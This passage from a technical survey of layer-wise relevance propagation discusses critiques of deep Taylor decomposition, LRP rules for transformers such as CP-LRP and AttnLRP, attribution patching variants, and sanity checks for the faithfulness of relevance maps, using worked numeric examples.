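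R_i = (∂f/∂x_i) · (x_i − x̃_i)

apart from any relevance left at the root itself. With zero as the root, this is gradient × input. Montavon and colleagues wanted a method that was more stable than the gradient, but with fixed roots the elaborate procedure leads back to it. The 0 rule, with all its roots at the origin, is a simple case.

The roots of most other rules move with the input, which creates the opposite problem. The layer below now also depends on how the root moves, and the theory puts almost no limits on this. For example, suppose two hidden neurons copy the inputs x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, and the output neuron computes max(0, a1 + a2 − 1) = 2. Both of the following procedures choose the root (0.5, 0.5) for this input and give the hidden neurons relevances of 1.5 and 0.5.

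| Root of the output neuron | Relevance of the first hidden neuron | Input that receives this 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always (0.5, 0.5) | x1 − 0.5 | x1 |
| (x1 − 1.5·x2, 1 − x1 + 1.5·x2) | 1.5·x2 | x2 |

The formula in the second row always gives a root, because its two coordinates add up to 1. Yet for a neuron that copies x1, it assigns all the relevance to x2. For some inputs the root has a negative coordinate, which is outside the possible values. This could be a reason to reject the formula, but Sixt and Landgraf point out that staying within those values is only a recommendation, and that the gamma rule can break it too. They conclude that the theory could justify any explanation and is therefore insufficient.

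In practice, LRP avoids this freedom by treating the factor c_k as constant, which ignores how the roots in higher layers move. This approximation gives users of the z-plus rule a single set of scores, but Taylor's theorem does not guarantee that these scores are close to those from an exact expansion.

Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function, such as softplus, would remove the linear regions and allow any point as a root. But Sixt and Landgraf show that each layer then adds another order of differentiation, so a network with n layers requires nth-order derivatives, and nobody knows how such chains of derivatives behave.

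They also tested whether the roots that the rules imply lie in the right region. Their network had ten inputs and three ReLU layers of ten neurons, with random weights and no positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, they calculated the roots explicitly and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input, which must be the same if both points are in the same region. With the gamma rule and γ = 1, the gradients matched for only 38.7% of the roots, while the theory requires 100%. The 0, w² and z-plus rules also fell short of 100%. A root is meant to remove whatever the neuron responded to, so it should change the network's output, but 13.85% of the gamma roots left the output unchanged. The scores agreed with those of the Captum library to within 10⁻⁸, so the test applies to the method as used in practice.

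Sixt and Landgraf did not train the network, because a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They expect deeper networks to do worse, since these have more regions. A root fails the test whether the gradient there differs slightly or completely, so the test does not measure how far the scores are from those of a valid expansion. It disproves the guarantee but does not show how large the error is in a trained network.

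### In defence of the rules

The first version of the deep Taylor paper already describes the factor as approximately constant, so a defender can reply that the method does not need the exactness that Sixt and Landgraf refute. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network Latent Structures*. They still regard deep Taylor decomposition as the mathematical justification of LRP, in the sense that LRP approximates a nonlinear network by a linear function in each layer. Montavon and Müller, who developed the original theory, are co-authors.

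This defence is fair to what Montavon and colleagues wrote, but an approximation justifies a method only if its error is small, and nobody in this debate bounds the error. The calculation with three activations shows that the error can be large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, which is the case the more elaborate rules are supposed to handle.

The other defence is that a rule can be useful even if its derivation fails. Kohlbrenner and colleagues chose their composites because they scored well, and their results don't depend on a Taylor expansion. *AttnLRP* (2024), published two years after the critique, derives rules for the attention layers of language models within the deep Taylor framework and supports them with measurements of faithfulness. In such work, researchers use the theory to find candidate rules and experiments to choose among them.

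Sixt and Landgraf object that the choice of rule then lies with the user. They find no principled way to select roots and note that later advice from the developers of LRP includes asking people which kind of explanation they understand best. A rule that people find easy to understand may still misrepresent the network. Judging rules by performance also relies heavily on the tests. For instance, z-plus maps can mark the right object even though Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found in *When Explanations Lie* that these maps hardly depend on the network's later layers.

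On my reading of the evidence, the second defence is stronger, because researchers can use a rule that passes good tests without accepting the Taylor argument. But the critique does rule out citing the theory as a reason to trust an untested map.

### New foundations proposed in 2026

Xiong and colleagues define relevance directly instead of deriving it from an expansion. Their basic unit is a walk, a path through the network that visits one neuron in each layer. A normalised relevance measure assigns a number, which may be negative, to every set of walks. The empty set gets 0, the set of all walks gets 1, and the union of two sets with no walk in common gets the sum of their relevances. A neuron's relevance is the total for all walks that pass through it.

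The 0 rule defines such a measure for the example network. The walks from x1, x2 and x3 through h1 have relevances of 3/7, −1/7 and 0, and those through h2 have 3/7, 2/7 and 0. Summing over walks gives x2 a relevance of 1/7 and h1 a relevance of 2/7. We can also compute the relevance of an input given a neuron. Given h1, x1 has a relevance of (3/7)/(2/7) = 1.5 and x2 has −0.5. Unlike a conditional probability, this relevance can exceed 1, because other walks through the same neuron can be negative.

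Once every walk has a score, the definition determines the relevance of any set of neurons, and Xiong and colleagues derive efficient algorithms to compute it. They show that, under mild conditions, existing LRP methods compute measures of this kind, apart from constant scale factors. Relevance adds up to 1 in every layer, so users can compare neurons from different layers. Xiong and colleagues use this to trace how groups of channels in VGG-16 work together on features of an image class.

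Their framework assumes conservation and additivity, so it cannot be used to argue for either. It clarifies what a rule computes, but it does not determine the scores of the walks or which rule to use. For example, the z-plus rule gives 2/7, 0 and 0 to the walks through h1 and 3/7, 2/7 and 0 to those through h2. These scores are an equally valid measure, and they double the relevance of x2.

Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, derive LRP from an optimisation problem. They treat relevance as a conserved flow, meaning that each neuron passes on as much as it receives. They compare this flow to a reference taken from the forward pass, which is the fraction of each neuron's input that came from each neuron below. Relative entropy measures how much two sets of fractions differ, and is zero only if they are identical. Gibaru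 and Nyiri prove that LRP is the only conserved flow whose relative entropy to the reference is zero.

If the reference counts only positive contributions, the result is the z-plus rule. In the example network, h2 gets 3/5 of its input from x1 and 2/5 from x2, so it passes 3 of its 5 units of relevance to x1 and 2 to x2. All of h1's positive input comes from x1, so x1 also gets h1's 2 units. The 0 rule needs a reference with negative fractions. Ordinary relative entropy is not defined for these, so Gibaru and Nyiri extend the definition to signed values. Their theory also covers networks that the Taylor argument does not, including those whose output jumps because they send each input to one of several specialised subnetworks.

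The proof shows that each rule is the unique solution to a precisely stated problem. But an entropy of zero means that the relevance is divided in exactly the fractions the user chose as the reference. Choosing a reference is therefore the same decision as choosing a root or a rule, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one choice over another.

Their new rule, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, compares the flows on whole connections instead of the fractions at each neuron. The forward flow is generally not conserved. For example, h1 receives a positive contribution of 3 from x1 but has an output of 2. The optimisation therefore has to find the conserved flow closest to the forward flow overall, which it does by repeated adjustment.

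Gibaru and Nyiri compared several rules on VGG-16 and found that all conserved the output up to rounding errors. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ changed the maps of the 0 rule by 1.5%, and those of the other rules by only 0.06% to 0.11%. This agrees with their proof that the 0 rule can jump where a ReLU switches on or off, while the z-plus rule is continuous there.

They also tested ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image network whose hidden values can be negative, and the z-plus rule lost part of its output. In a test based on removing pixels, the most faithful rule was a variant of the alpha-beta rule that gives each neuron its own weights. It divides a neuron's value by the largest value in the layer, then assigns that fraction of the relevance to the positive contributions and the rest to the negative ones. In the example network, h1 has a fraction of 2/5, so it would give 0.8 to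 x1 and 1.2 to x2, even though x2 lowers h1. A positive score under this rule can therefore mean that an input strongly raised or lowered a neuron's value.

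## Adapting relevance propagation to transformers and language models

The propagation rules in the last two sections apply to neurons that multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add up the results. Transformers also multiply and divide computed values by one another. These operations have no fixed weights, so the standard rules do not determine how to divide relevance among their inputs.

### Attention and layer normalisation

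A transformer represents each token as a vector, and its attention layers pass information between tokens. An attention layer computes three further vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query q by the key k_i of every token i. The result is an attention logit z_i, which the softmax converts into an attention weight p_i. The output o is the average of the values v_i with these weights:

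z_i = q·k_i / √d

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_m e^(z_m)

o = Σ_i p_i·v_i

Here d is the length of the key vectors. An attention layer runs several of these calculations, known as attention heads, in parallel. Attention layers alternate with small networks of ordinary neurons, or multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each layer adds its output to a running total for every token, called the residual stream.

Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range. It subtracts the mean of a vector from each component and divides by the standard deviation:

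y_i = (x_i − mean) / √(variance + ε)

Unlike batch normalisation, it calculates its mean and standard deviation afresh for every input, so a programmer cannot merge it into a neighbouring layer.

### Where gradient × input fails

Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens with logits of 1.10 and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The tokens' values are single numbers, 8 and 4. The output is 0.75·8 + 0.25·4 = 6 + 1 = 7.

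Gradient × input gives the two values scores of 6 and 1, which already add up to the output of 7. But the attention weights also depend on the query and the keys, so the query and the first token's key each get a score of 0.82, which brings the total to 8.65. In general, gradient × input counts a product once for each factor, so for a·b it gives a·b to both a and b.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that the excess depends on the covariance between the attention logits and the token vectors. This covariance is unlikely to be zero, because the attention head calculates the logits from those same vectors.

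They also prove that layer normalisation has the opposite effect. The total relevance below the layer is the total above it multiplied by ε / (variance + ε), and since ε is tiny, almost no relevance remains. For example, ignoring ε, the layer turns every pair of inputs whose first number is larger, such as (3, 1), into (1, −1). Small changes to the inputs therefore don't affect the output, so the gradient and both inputs' scores are zero. In a transformer that classified digits, the sums of the gradient × input scores were almost anticorrelated with the outputs they were meant to explain.

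### CP-LRP: holding the attention weights constant

The solution of Ali and colleagues, now known as CP-LRP, is to treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. Both operations then become weighted sums, and the 0 rule applies. For one attention output it reads

R(v_i) = (p_i·v_i / Σ_m p_m·v_m) · R(o)

In the example, the tokens get relevances of 6 and 1, and the query gets none. For the normalised pair, the standard deviation is 1, so the first output is 0.5·3 − 0.5·1 = 1. If this output has a relevance of 5, the inputs get 7.5 and −2.5.

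In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out that LRP already used this rule for LSTM gates, where the signal receives all the relevance. Programmers can implement it by excluding the constants from the gradient calculation and then applying gradient × input, which takes no more computation than an ordinary gradient.

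Ali and colleagues tested the two changes on nine datasets of film reviews, tweets, dialogue, molecules and digits. For texts, they started with blank tokens, restored the original ones in order of relevance and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed. The area under the resulting curve, averaged over the nine datasets, was 0.73 for gradient × input, 0.74 with only the attention rule, 0.78 with only the normalisation rule and 0.78 with both. Most of the improvement therefore came from the normalisation rule. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, the attention rule alone was slightly worse than gradient × input.

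### AttnLRP: sharing relevance with the attention weights

CP-LRP cannot explain why a head attended to one token and not another, because no relevance reaches the queries and keys. *AttnLRP* instead divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors:

R(p_i) = R(v_i) = (p_i·v_i / (2·o)) · R(o)

The relevance of the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax. AttnLRP uses a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual logits, which gives

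R(z_i) = z_i · (R(p_i) − p_i · Σ_m R(p_m))

Each logit is itself the product of a query and a key, which get half of its relevance each.

In the example, the two values receive relevances of 3 and 0.5, and so do the two attention weights. The softmax rule gives the first logit 1.10·(3 − 0.75·3.5) = 0.41 and the second logit 0. The values and logits together have a relevance of 3.91, and the other 3.09 is lost. *AttnLRP* justifies this loss by comparing the softmax to a neuron with a bias. When all N logits are zero, each attention weight is still 1/N, and this default share does not come from the input. Arras and colleagues note that the softmax rule is gradient × input for that layer and does not conserve relevance.

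The next table compares the methods for this attention head. Each leave-one-out effect comes from masking one token, which makes the softmax redistribute that token's weight over the others.

| Method | First token | Second token | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 6.82 | 1 | 0.82 | 8.65 |
| CP-LRP | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| AttnLRP | 3.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 3.91 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 3 | −1 | – | 2 |

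Hiding the second token raises the output from 7 to 8, because all the attention then goes to the first token, which has the larger value. None of the three attribution methods gives the second token a negative score.

Another weakness of the softmax rule is that adding 1 to both logits changes their relevance from 0.41 and 0 to 0.79 and −0.38, even though the attention weights and the output stay the same.

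AttnLRP uses the epsilon rule for linear layers. It adds the gamma rule only in vision transformers, because the maps for language models had no visible noise. AttnLRP outperformed the alternatives on measures of faithfulness in Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. Arras and colleagues later showed that AttnLRP can also run as gradient × input with modified gradients, which is faster and simpler than the original software. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies this form to forecasting models, averaging the size of each input's relevance over many cases to get one score per input for the whole dataset.

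### The order of multiplication

Dividing a product equally has an awkward consequence when there are more than two factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it with 2·3·4 = 24.

| Calculation | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2·3)·4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2·(3·4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 24 | 24 | 24 |

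In the first row, the last multiplication assigns a score of 12 to the factor 4 and 12 to the product 2·3, whose score is then split into 6 for the 2 and 6 for the 3. The second row groups the factors differently, which swaps the scores of 2 and 4. The function, its output and its gradient are the same in both cases. LRP scores for max(x1, x2) likewise depended on how the network computed the maximum.

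Attention without a softmax is a product of three matrices, the queries, keys and values, so a program can get the same result by multiplying the queries and keys first or the keys and values first. You et al. built both versions with the same weights and trained them to recognise small images of digits. The AttnLRP scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other. Their correlations with the leave-one-out effects were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with the leave-one-out effects, so scores that don't depend on the implementation can still be poor.

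In a standard transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications and fixes their order. The experiment therefore does not prove that two versions of an ordinary language model would get different scores. You et al. suggest treating a larger part of the attention calculation as a single operation. For 2·3·4 = 24, this could mean giving each factor a third of the output, which is 8, however the factors are grouped.

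### CP-LRP and AttnLRP on BERT

You and colleagues also compared the two methods on BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, in versions trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used two datasets, SST, which contains single sentences, and IMDB, which contains whole reviews. They calculated leave-one-out effects by masking one token at a time and measuring the drop in the predicted class's logit. For the deletion measure, they removed tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and took the difference between the two results. A larger difference means the scores separate important tokens from unimportant ones more clearly.

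| Ranking | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, deletion | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out effects | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Neither CP-LRP nor AttnLRP is better overall. On SST, CP-LRP agrees much better with the leave-one-out effects, but AttnLRP is slightly better on the deletion measure. On IMDB, the two methods correlate almost equally with the leave-one-out effects, and CP-LRP is better on deletion.

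The last row helps to explain why the measures disagree. Ranking tokens by their leave-one-out effects gives a lower deletion result than either LRP method, and less than half as high on IMDB. A long review may praise a film in ten different ways, so removing one word of praise hardly matters, although removing all the praise would. The IMDB comparison also mixes two scales, since the deletion test removed blocks of 16 tokens while the leave-one-out effects came from removing single tokens.

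You et al. suspect that the softmax rule causes much of AttnLRP's disagreement with leave-one-out. If the attention weights are all equal, the rule may spread relevance over tokens that do not matter. If the logits are large but similar, the derivative at the actual input may poorly predict the effect of removing a token, which is another case of saturation.

To locate the error, they replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in some of the layers. Changing only the last six layers raised the correlation on SST from 0.22 to 0.55, whereas changing only the first six raised it to 0.29. The best deletion result on SST, 0.98, came from a mixture that kept AttnLRP in the first layer and used CP-LRP in the other eleven. This mixture beat both pure methods on deletion and matched CP-LRP on correlation. However, it was the best of many combinations tried on the same data, and on IMDB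 it gained almost nothing over CP-LRP.

CP-LRP seems the better starting point for approximating leave-one-out effects. AttnLRP is necessary when the question is about the queries and keys, for example which token caused a head to attend where it did.

### Relevance for word order

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier LRP methods for transformers lose the relevance that belongs to this positional information. Their method treats each input as a token paired with its position.

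Some models learn a vector for every position and add it to the token's vector. The epsilon rule can divide relevance between the two parts of this sum. If the token contributes 3 to one component and its position contributes 1, and the component has a relevance of 8, the token gets 6 and the position gets 2. A method that reports only the token's relevance leaves out the 2 assigned to the position.

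Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues apply AttnLRP's product rule to this rotation, so the rotation gets half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. This would not work with CP-LRP, which passes no relevance to queries or keys. Because the rotation happens in every layer, they collect the positional relevance from each layer, discard the negative parts and add the rest to the token's score.

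The same test of restoring tokens in order of relevance, run on Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on IMDB, gave an area under the curve of 0.779 for AttnLRP, 0.771 for positional relevance alone and 0.796 for the combined scores. With Llama 3 8B, the combined scores raised the result from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on next-token prediction. In vision transformers, the combined scores were better at finding unimportant parts of an image but worse than AttnLRP in half the tests that removed the most important parts first.

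Positional relevance contains information, since it does nearly as well by itself as AttnLRP. But the improvement also depends on how Bakish and colleagues add up the scores. When they did not collect the positive parts separately for each layer, the result on Llama 2 fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. Discarding negative parts also means the final scores no longer add up to the output and cannot show evidence against it.

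### Covering new architectures automatically

DynamicLRP, the operation-by-operation method of Lee and Millan Arias, needs no new rules for most new architectures. It fully covered GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and nearly all of Mamba, a language model that uses no attention.

Residual connections complicate DynamicLRP's search for missing values. The addition at the end of the connection needs both of its inputs, but the two paths back from it meet at an earlier operation. That operation cannot start until relevance has arrived along both paths, while one path is waiting for a value that lies beyond the operation. DynamicLRP resolves this deadlock by continuing the search for values before the relevance arrives.

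Lee and Millan Arias tested DynamicLRP on models that answer questions about a passage by picking out part of it. The token with the most relevance lay inside the model's answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. This is a lenient test, because it does not check whether the method identified the words that led the model to that answer. In a patch-removal test on a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, while gradient × input scored about zero. DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second, compared with 6.0 for AttnLRP, but used 1.6 GB of memory instead of 0.96 GB. For this comparison, Lee and Millan Arias followed CP-LRP in sending no relevance through the softmax.

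### From input tokens to internal components

LRP calculates a score for every neuron it passes through, so a user can stop at any layer and read the scores there. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used this to score the attention heads of an early transformer. *AttnLRP* uses the scores to find neurons worth manipulating. In one example, a model completed the sentence "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". Disabling a neuron associated with cold and activating others changed the answer to "Desert" or "Candy Store".

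Such interventions are the usual way to test whether a component matters. Activation patching uses two prompts, for example "When Tom and Anna went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is "Anna", and a copy with the names exchanged, where it is "Tom". The researcher runs the model on the original prompt but replaces one component's activation a with its value a′ from the copy. The effect is the resulting change in a number L, such as the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom":

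effect = L(a′) − L(a)

Testing every component this way takes a separate run for each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

This estimate is the linear term of a Taylor expansion around the original activation, so it can be wrong for the same reasons as any first-order expansion. In the example network, it predicts a drop of 6 when x1 changes from 3 to 0, but the true drop is 5.

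### RelP: replacing the gradient with LRP coefficients

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula of attribution patching but replace the gradient with ρ, the factor by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance. The estimate becomes

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ρ

RelP uses the 0 rule for linear layers and holds the standard deviation constant in layer normalisation. The GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, which RelP also holds constant. Where a model multiplies two signals, as in the MLPs of Qwen2 and Gemma 2, each gets half the relevance. RelP uses no special rule for attention. For a plain ReLU network without biases, these rules reproduce the gradient, so RelP would also predict a drop of 6 in the example network. Any improvement over attribution patching must come from how RelP treats the other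 operations.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both methods on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Tom and Anna, in eight models. The table shows, for five of the models, the correlation between each method's estimates and the true effects of activation patching.

| Model | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, RelP | Attention outputs, gradient | Attention outputs, RelP | MLP outputs, gradient | MLP outputs, RelP |
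|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models, and the improvement for MLP outputs in GPT-2 was very large. Its estimates were much worse for Qwen2 7B, the largest model in the test. The estimates can also be off by a constant factor even when the correlation is high, which is a problem if a researcher needs the size of an effect rather than only a ranking.

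Another experiment compared RelP with integrated gradients at finding the parts of Pythia-70M that make a verb agree with its subject. The candidates were features from sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of more interpretable features. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance on the task, whereas it took roughly 1,500 ordinary neurons to account for half. RelP's selections preserved about as much performance as those of integrated gradients, but RelP needed only one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten steps along its path.

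### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the gradient and estimate what the linear term leaves out. With δ = a′ − a, their formula is

effect ≈ δ · ∂L/∂a + ½ · δᵀHδ

The Hessian H contains the second derivatives of L with respect to the activation. It would be far too large to compute in full, but the formula needs only its product with δ, which takes one extra backward pass. If one step is too coarse, the method divides the change from a to a′ into several smaller steps and applies the formula to each.

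The second-order term must include the curvature of all the later layers. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature differed from that of the patched neuron's own activation function by a factor of 2 to 66, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%.

They tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The three tasks were to identify the right name, as above, to recall a fact and to compare numbers. They measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

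| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, numbers | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works well for names and numbers in most models, but hardly helps with facts, where errors of about 50% remain. In Pythia-410M, the activations changed so much that a single second-order step more than doubled the error, but five steps brought it below its original level.

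The second-order term also doesn't help in the example network. A ReLU has no curvature except at the point where it switches, so the term is zero and the predicted drop for x1 stays at 6. Recalculating the gradient over five steps changes the prediction to 5.4, because h1 is off in the last step.

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to flag linear estimates that may be unreliable. They divide its size by that of the linear estimate and correct only the components where this ratio is high. On the names task in GPT-2, this achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. One attention head in that model, known from earlier work to detect repeated names, ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, above the suggested limit of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

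Zhang and Wang leave RelP out of their comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail, so it is unclear which method is more accurate. RelP needs less computation, and its LRP rules change the calculation in every later layer, not just at the patched component. The second-order method, however, indicates which estimates are doubtful. With either method, it is practical to check the few highest-ranked components with activation patching itself.

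### Changing a model's relevance while it runs

*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses LRP to alter a model's answers. Models that take images or sound as well as text sometimes describe things that are not in the input. Using AttnLRP, Allouche and Keshet found that text tokens received most of the relevance, and that this imbalance tended to be greatest when the answer was wrong.

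LIME adjusts the keys and values in all layers before the model produces each token. It chooses adjustments that increase the share of relevance assigned to the image or sound, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. It discards the adjustments after each token and never changes the model's weights. LIME requires a lot of computation because it has to differentiate the relevance scores, which already contain derivatives.

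On questions about whether an object appears in a photograph, LIME raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8% to 87.9%. The share of sentences in its image descriptions that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 52% to 42.7%. Some of this drop may come from mentioning fewer objects overall, because the share of objects actually present that the descriptions covered also fell, from 75.2% to 72%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of sentences mentioning a nonexistent object fell from 25.6% to 21.2%, and coverage rose slightly.

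These results suggest that the balance of relevance between text and image partly reflects how the models reach their answers. They are weaker evidence that the scores of individual tokens do. MemVR, a competing method that does not use LRP, reached 86.9% on the same questions.

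## Testing whether a relevance map reflects the model

Different propagation rules divide the same output differently, and the Taylor argument does not establish which division to trust. Users therefore have to test the scores for faithfulness, which is how well they reflect what the model computes rather than how sensible they look. No single test is conclusive, so it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least effort and continue only if the scores pass.

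### Adding up the scores

The easiest test is to add up the scores and compare the sum with the output. With LRP, the user can do this after every layer. A sudden change in the sum between two layers shows where relevance was lost, for example at a normalisation layer that the user forgot to merge.

The relevance scores should sum to f(x) for LRP and to f(x) − f(x′) for integrated gradients. This test does not apply to sensitivity analysis. With LRP, a gap may come from biases and ε rather than a programming mistake, as Higgs and colleagues note. To check for a mistake, a user can copy the network, set ε and all biases to zero in the copy, and apply the 0 rule. In a ReLU network, the scores should then match gradient × input and sum to the copy's output, apart from rounding errors.

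This test catches mistakes in the code but not bad explanations, since many different sets of scores have the same sum.

### Randomising the weights

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses that knowledge. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. First, they replaced the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back towards the input, and compared the map after each stage with the original. Second, they trained smaller networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about the real classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

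Sensitivity maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed the first test because its maps stayed the same at every stage. (A bug in the code exaggerated this result. Sixt and colleagues found that it kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random.)

The results for gradient × input and integrated gradients depend on how one compares the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation between the absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remains because it comes from the input. The black background of a handwritten digit has the value zero and never receives relevance, so even a random network produces a map in the shape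 of the digit.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces images strikingly similar to some relevance maps. They explain this with a single-layer convolutional network, in which the derivative for a pixel depends only on which neurons around it are active. In a uniform area the same neurons are active everywhere, so all pixels there get the same derivative and only the edges stand out. A map that traces an object may therefore reveal little about the trained network.

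### How a map can forget the class

A simpler test is to keep the weights fixed and produce a map for a different class. Sixt and colleagues ran this test and the randomisation test on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 photographs. They compared maps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. With the z-plus rule, the map for a random class was almost identical to the map for the correct class. Methods that passed had similarities between 0.4 and 0.8.

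Passing relevance down through a layer multiplies it by a matrix. Each column holds the fractions of one neuron's relevance that go to the neurons below, and under the z-plus rule none of these fractions is negative. For example, in a network with two neurons in every layer, the matrix for each layer could have rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). Each column adds up to 1, and each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance to one neuron below and one third to the other.

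| Layers passed | Scores when explaining class A | Scores when explaining class B | Difference in first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.04 |

Each layer divides the difference between the classes by three. After ten layers the difference is about 0.00002, and both maps give each neuron practically half of the relevance.

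Negative fractions keep the relevance maps for different classes distinct, but they can make the scores far larger than the output they explain. If each neuron gives 2 units to one neuron below and −1 to the other for every unit it receives, three layers turn a relevance of 1 into scores of 14 and −13 for class A, and −13 and 14 for class B. A rule that ignores negative contributions reduces this noise but also tends to remove the differences between classes.

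Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix whose columns are all multiples of one another. The starting relevance then affects only the overall size of the scores, which users normally remove when they draw the map. To measure the effect in real networks, they inserted two random sets of relevance at an upper layer, propagated both downwards and compared them by cosine similarity. With the z-plus rule, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in a network with six layers. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also made the two sets converge, but the 0 rule did not.

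The composites of Kohlbrenner and colleagues, which use the 0 or epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, only partly solve the problem. On VGG-16, their maps change with the class. But Sixt and colleagues found that the upper layers affect only how strongly the map highlights each area of the image, not which details stand out within it. This would explain how a composite can separate a dog from a cat elsewhere in the picture. On ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer, the convergence remained.

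This failure can go unnoticed in common image collections because most of their photographs show objects of only one class. The failure may also do little harm in some applications. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans in which local features are enough to predict Alzheimer's disease and nothing points to a competing class. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps as showing the input information that the network uses, rather than a score for each input.

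### Objections to randomisation tests

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a group that includes several developers of LRP, object to ranking explanation methods by how much their maps change. They first argue that pure noise would rank highest, because structural similarity depends on the covariance between two maps, which is zero on average if both consist of independent random numbers. Gradient-based methods may therefore do well partly because their maps are noisy.

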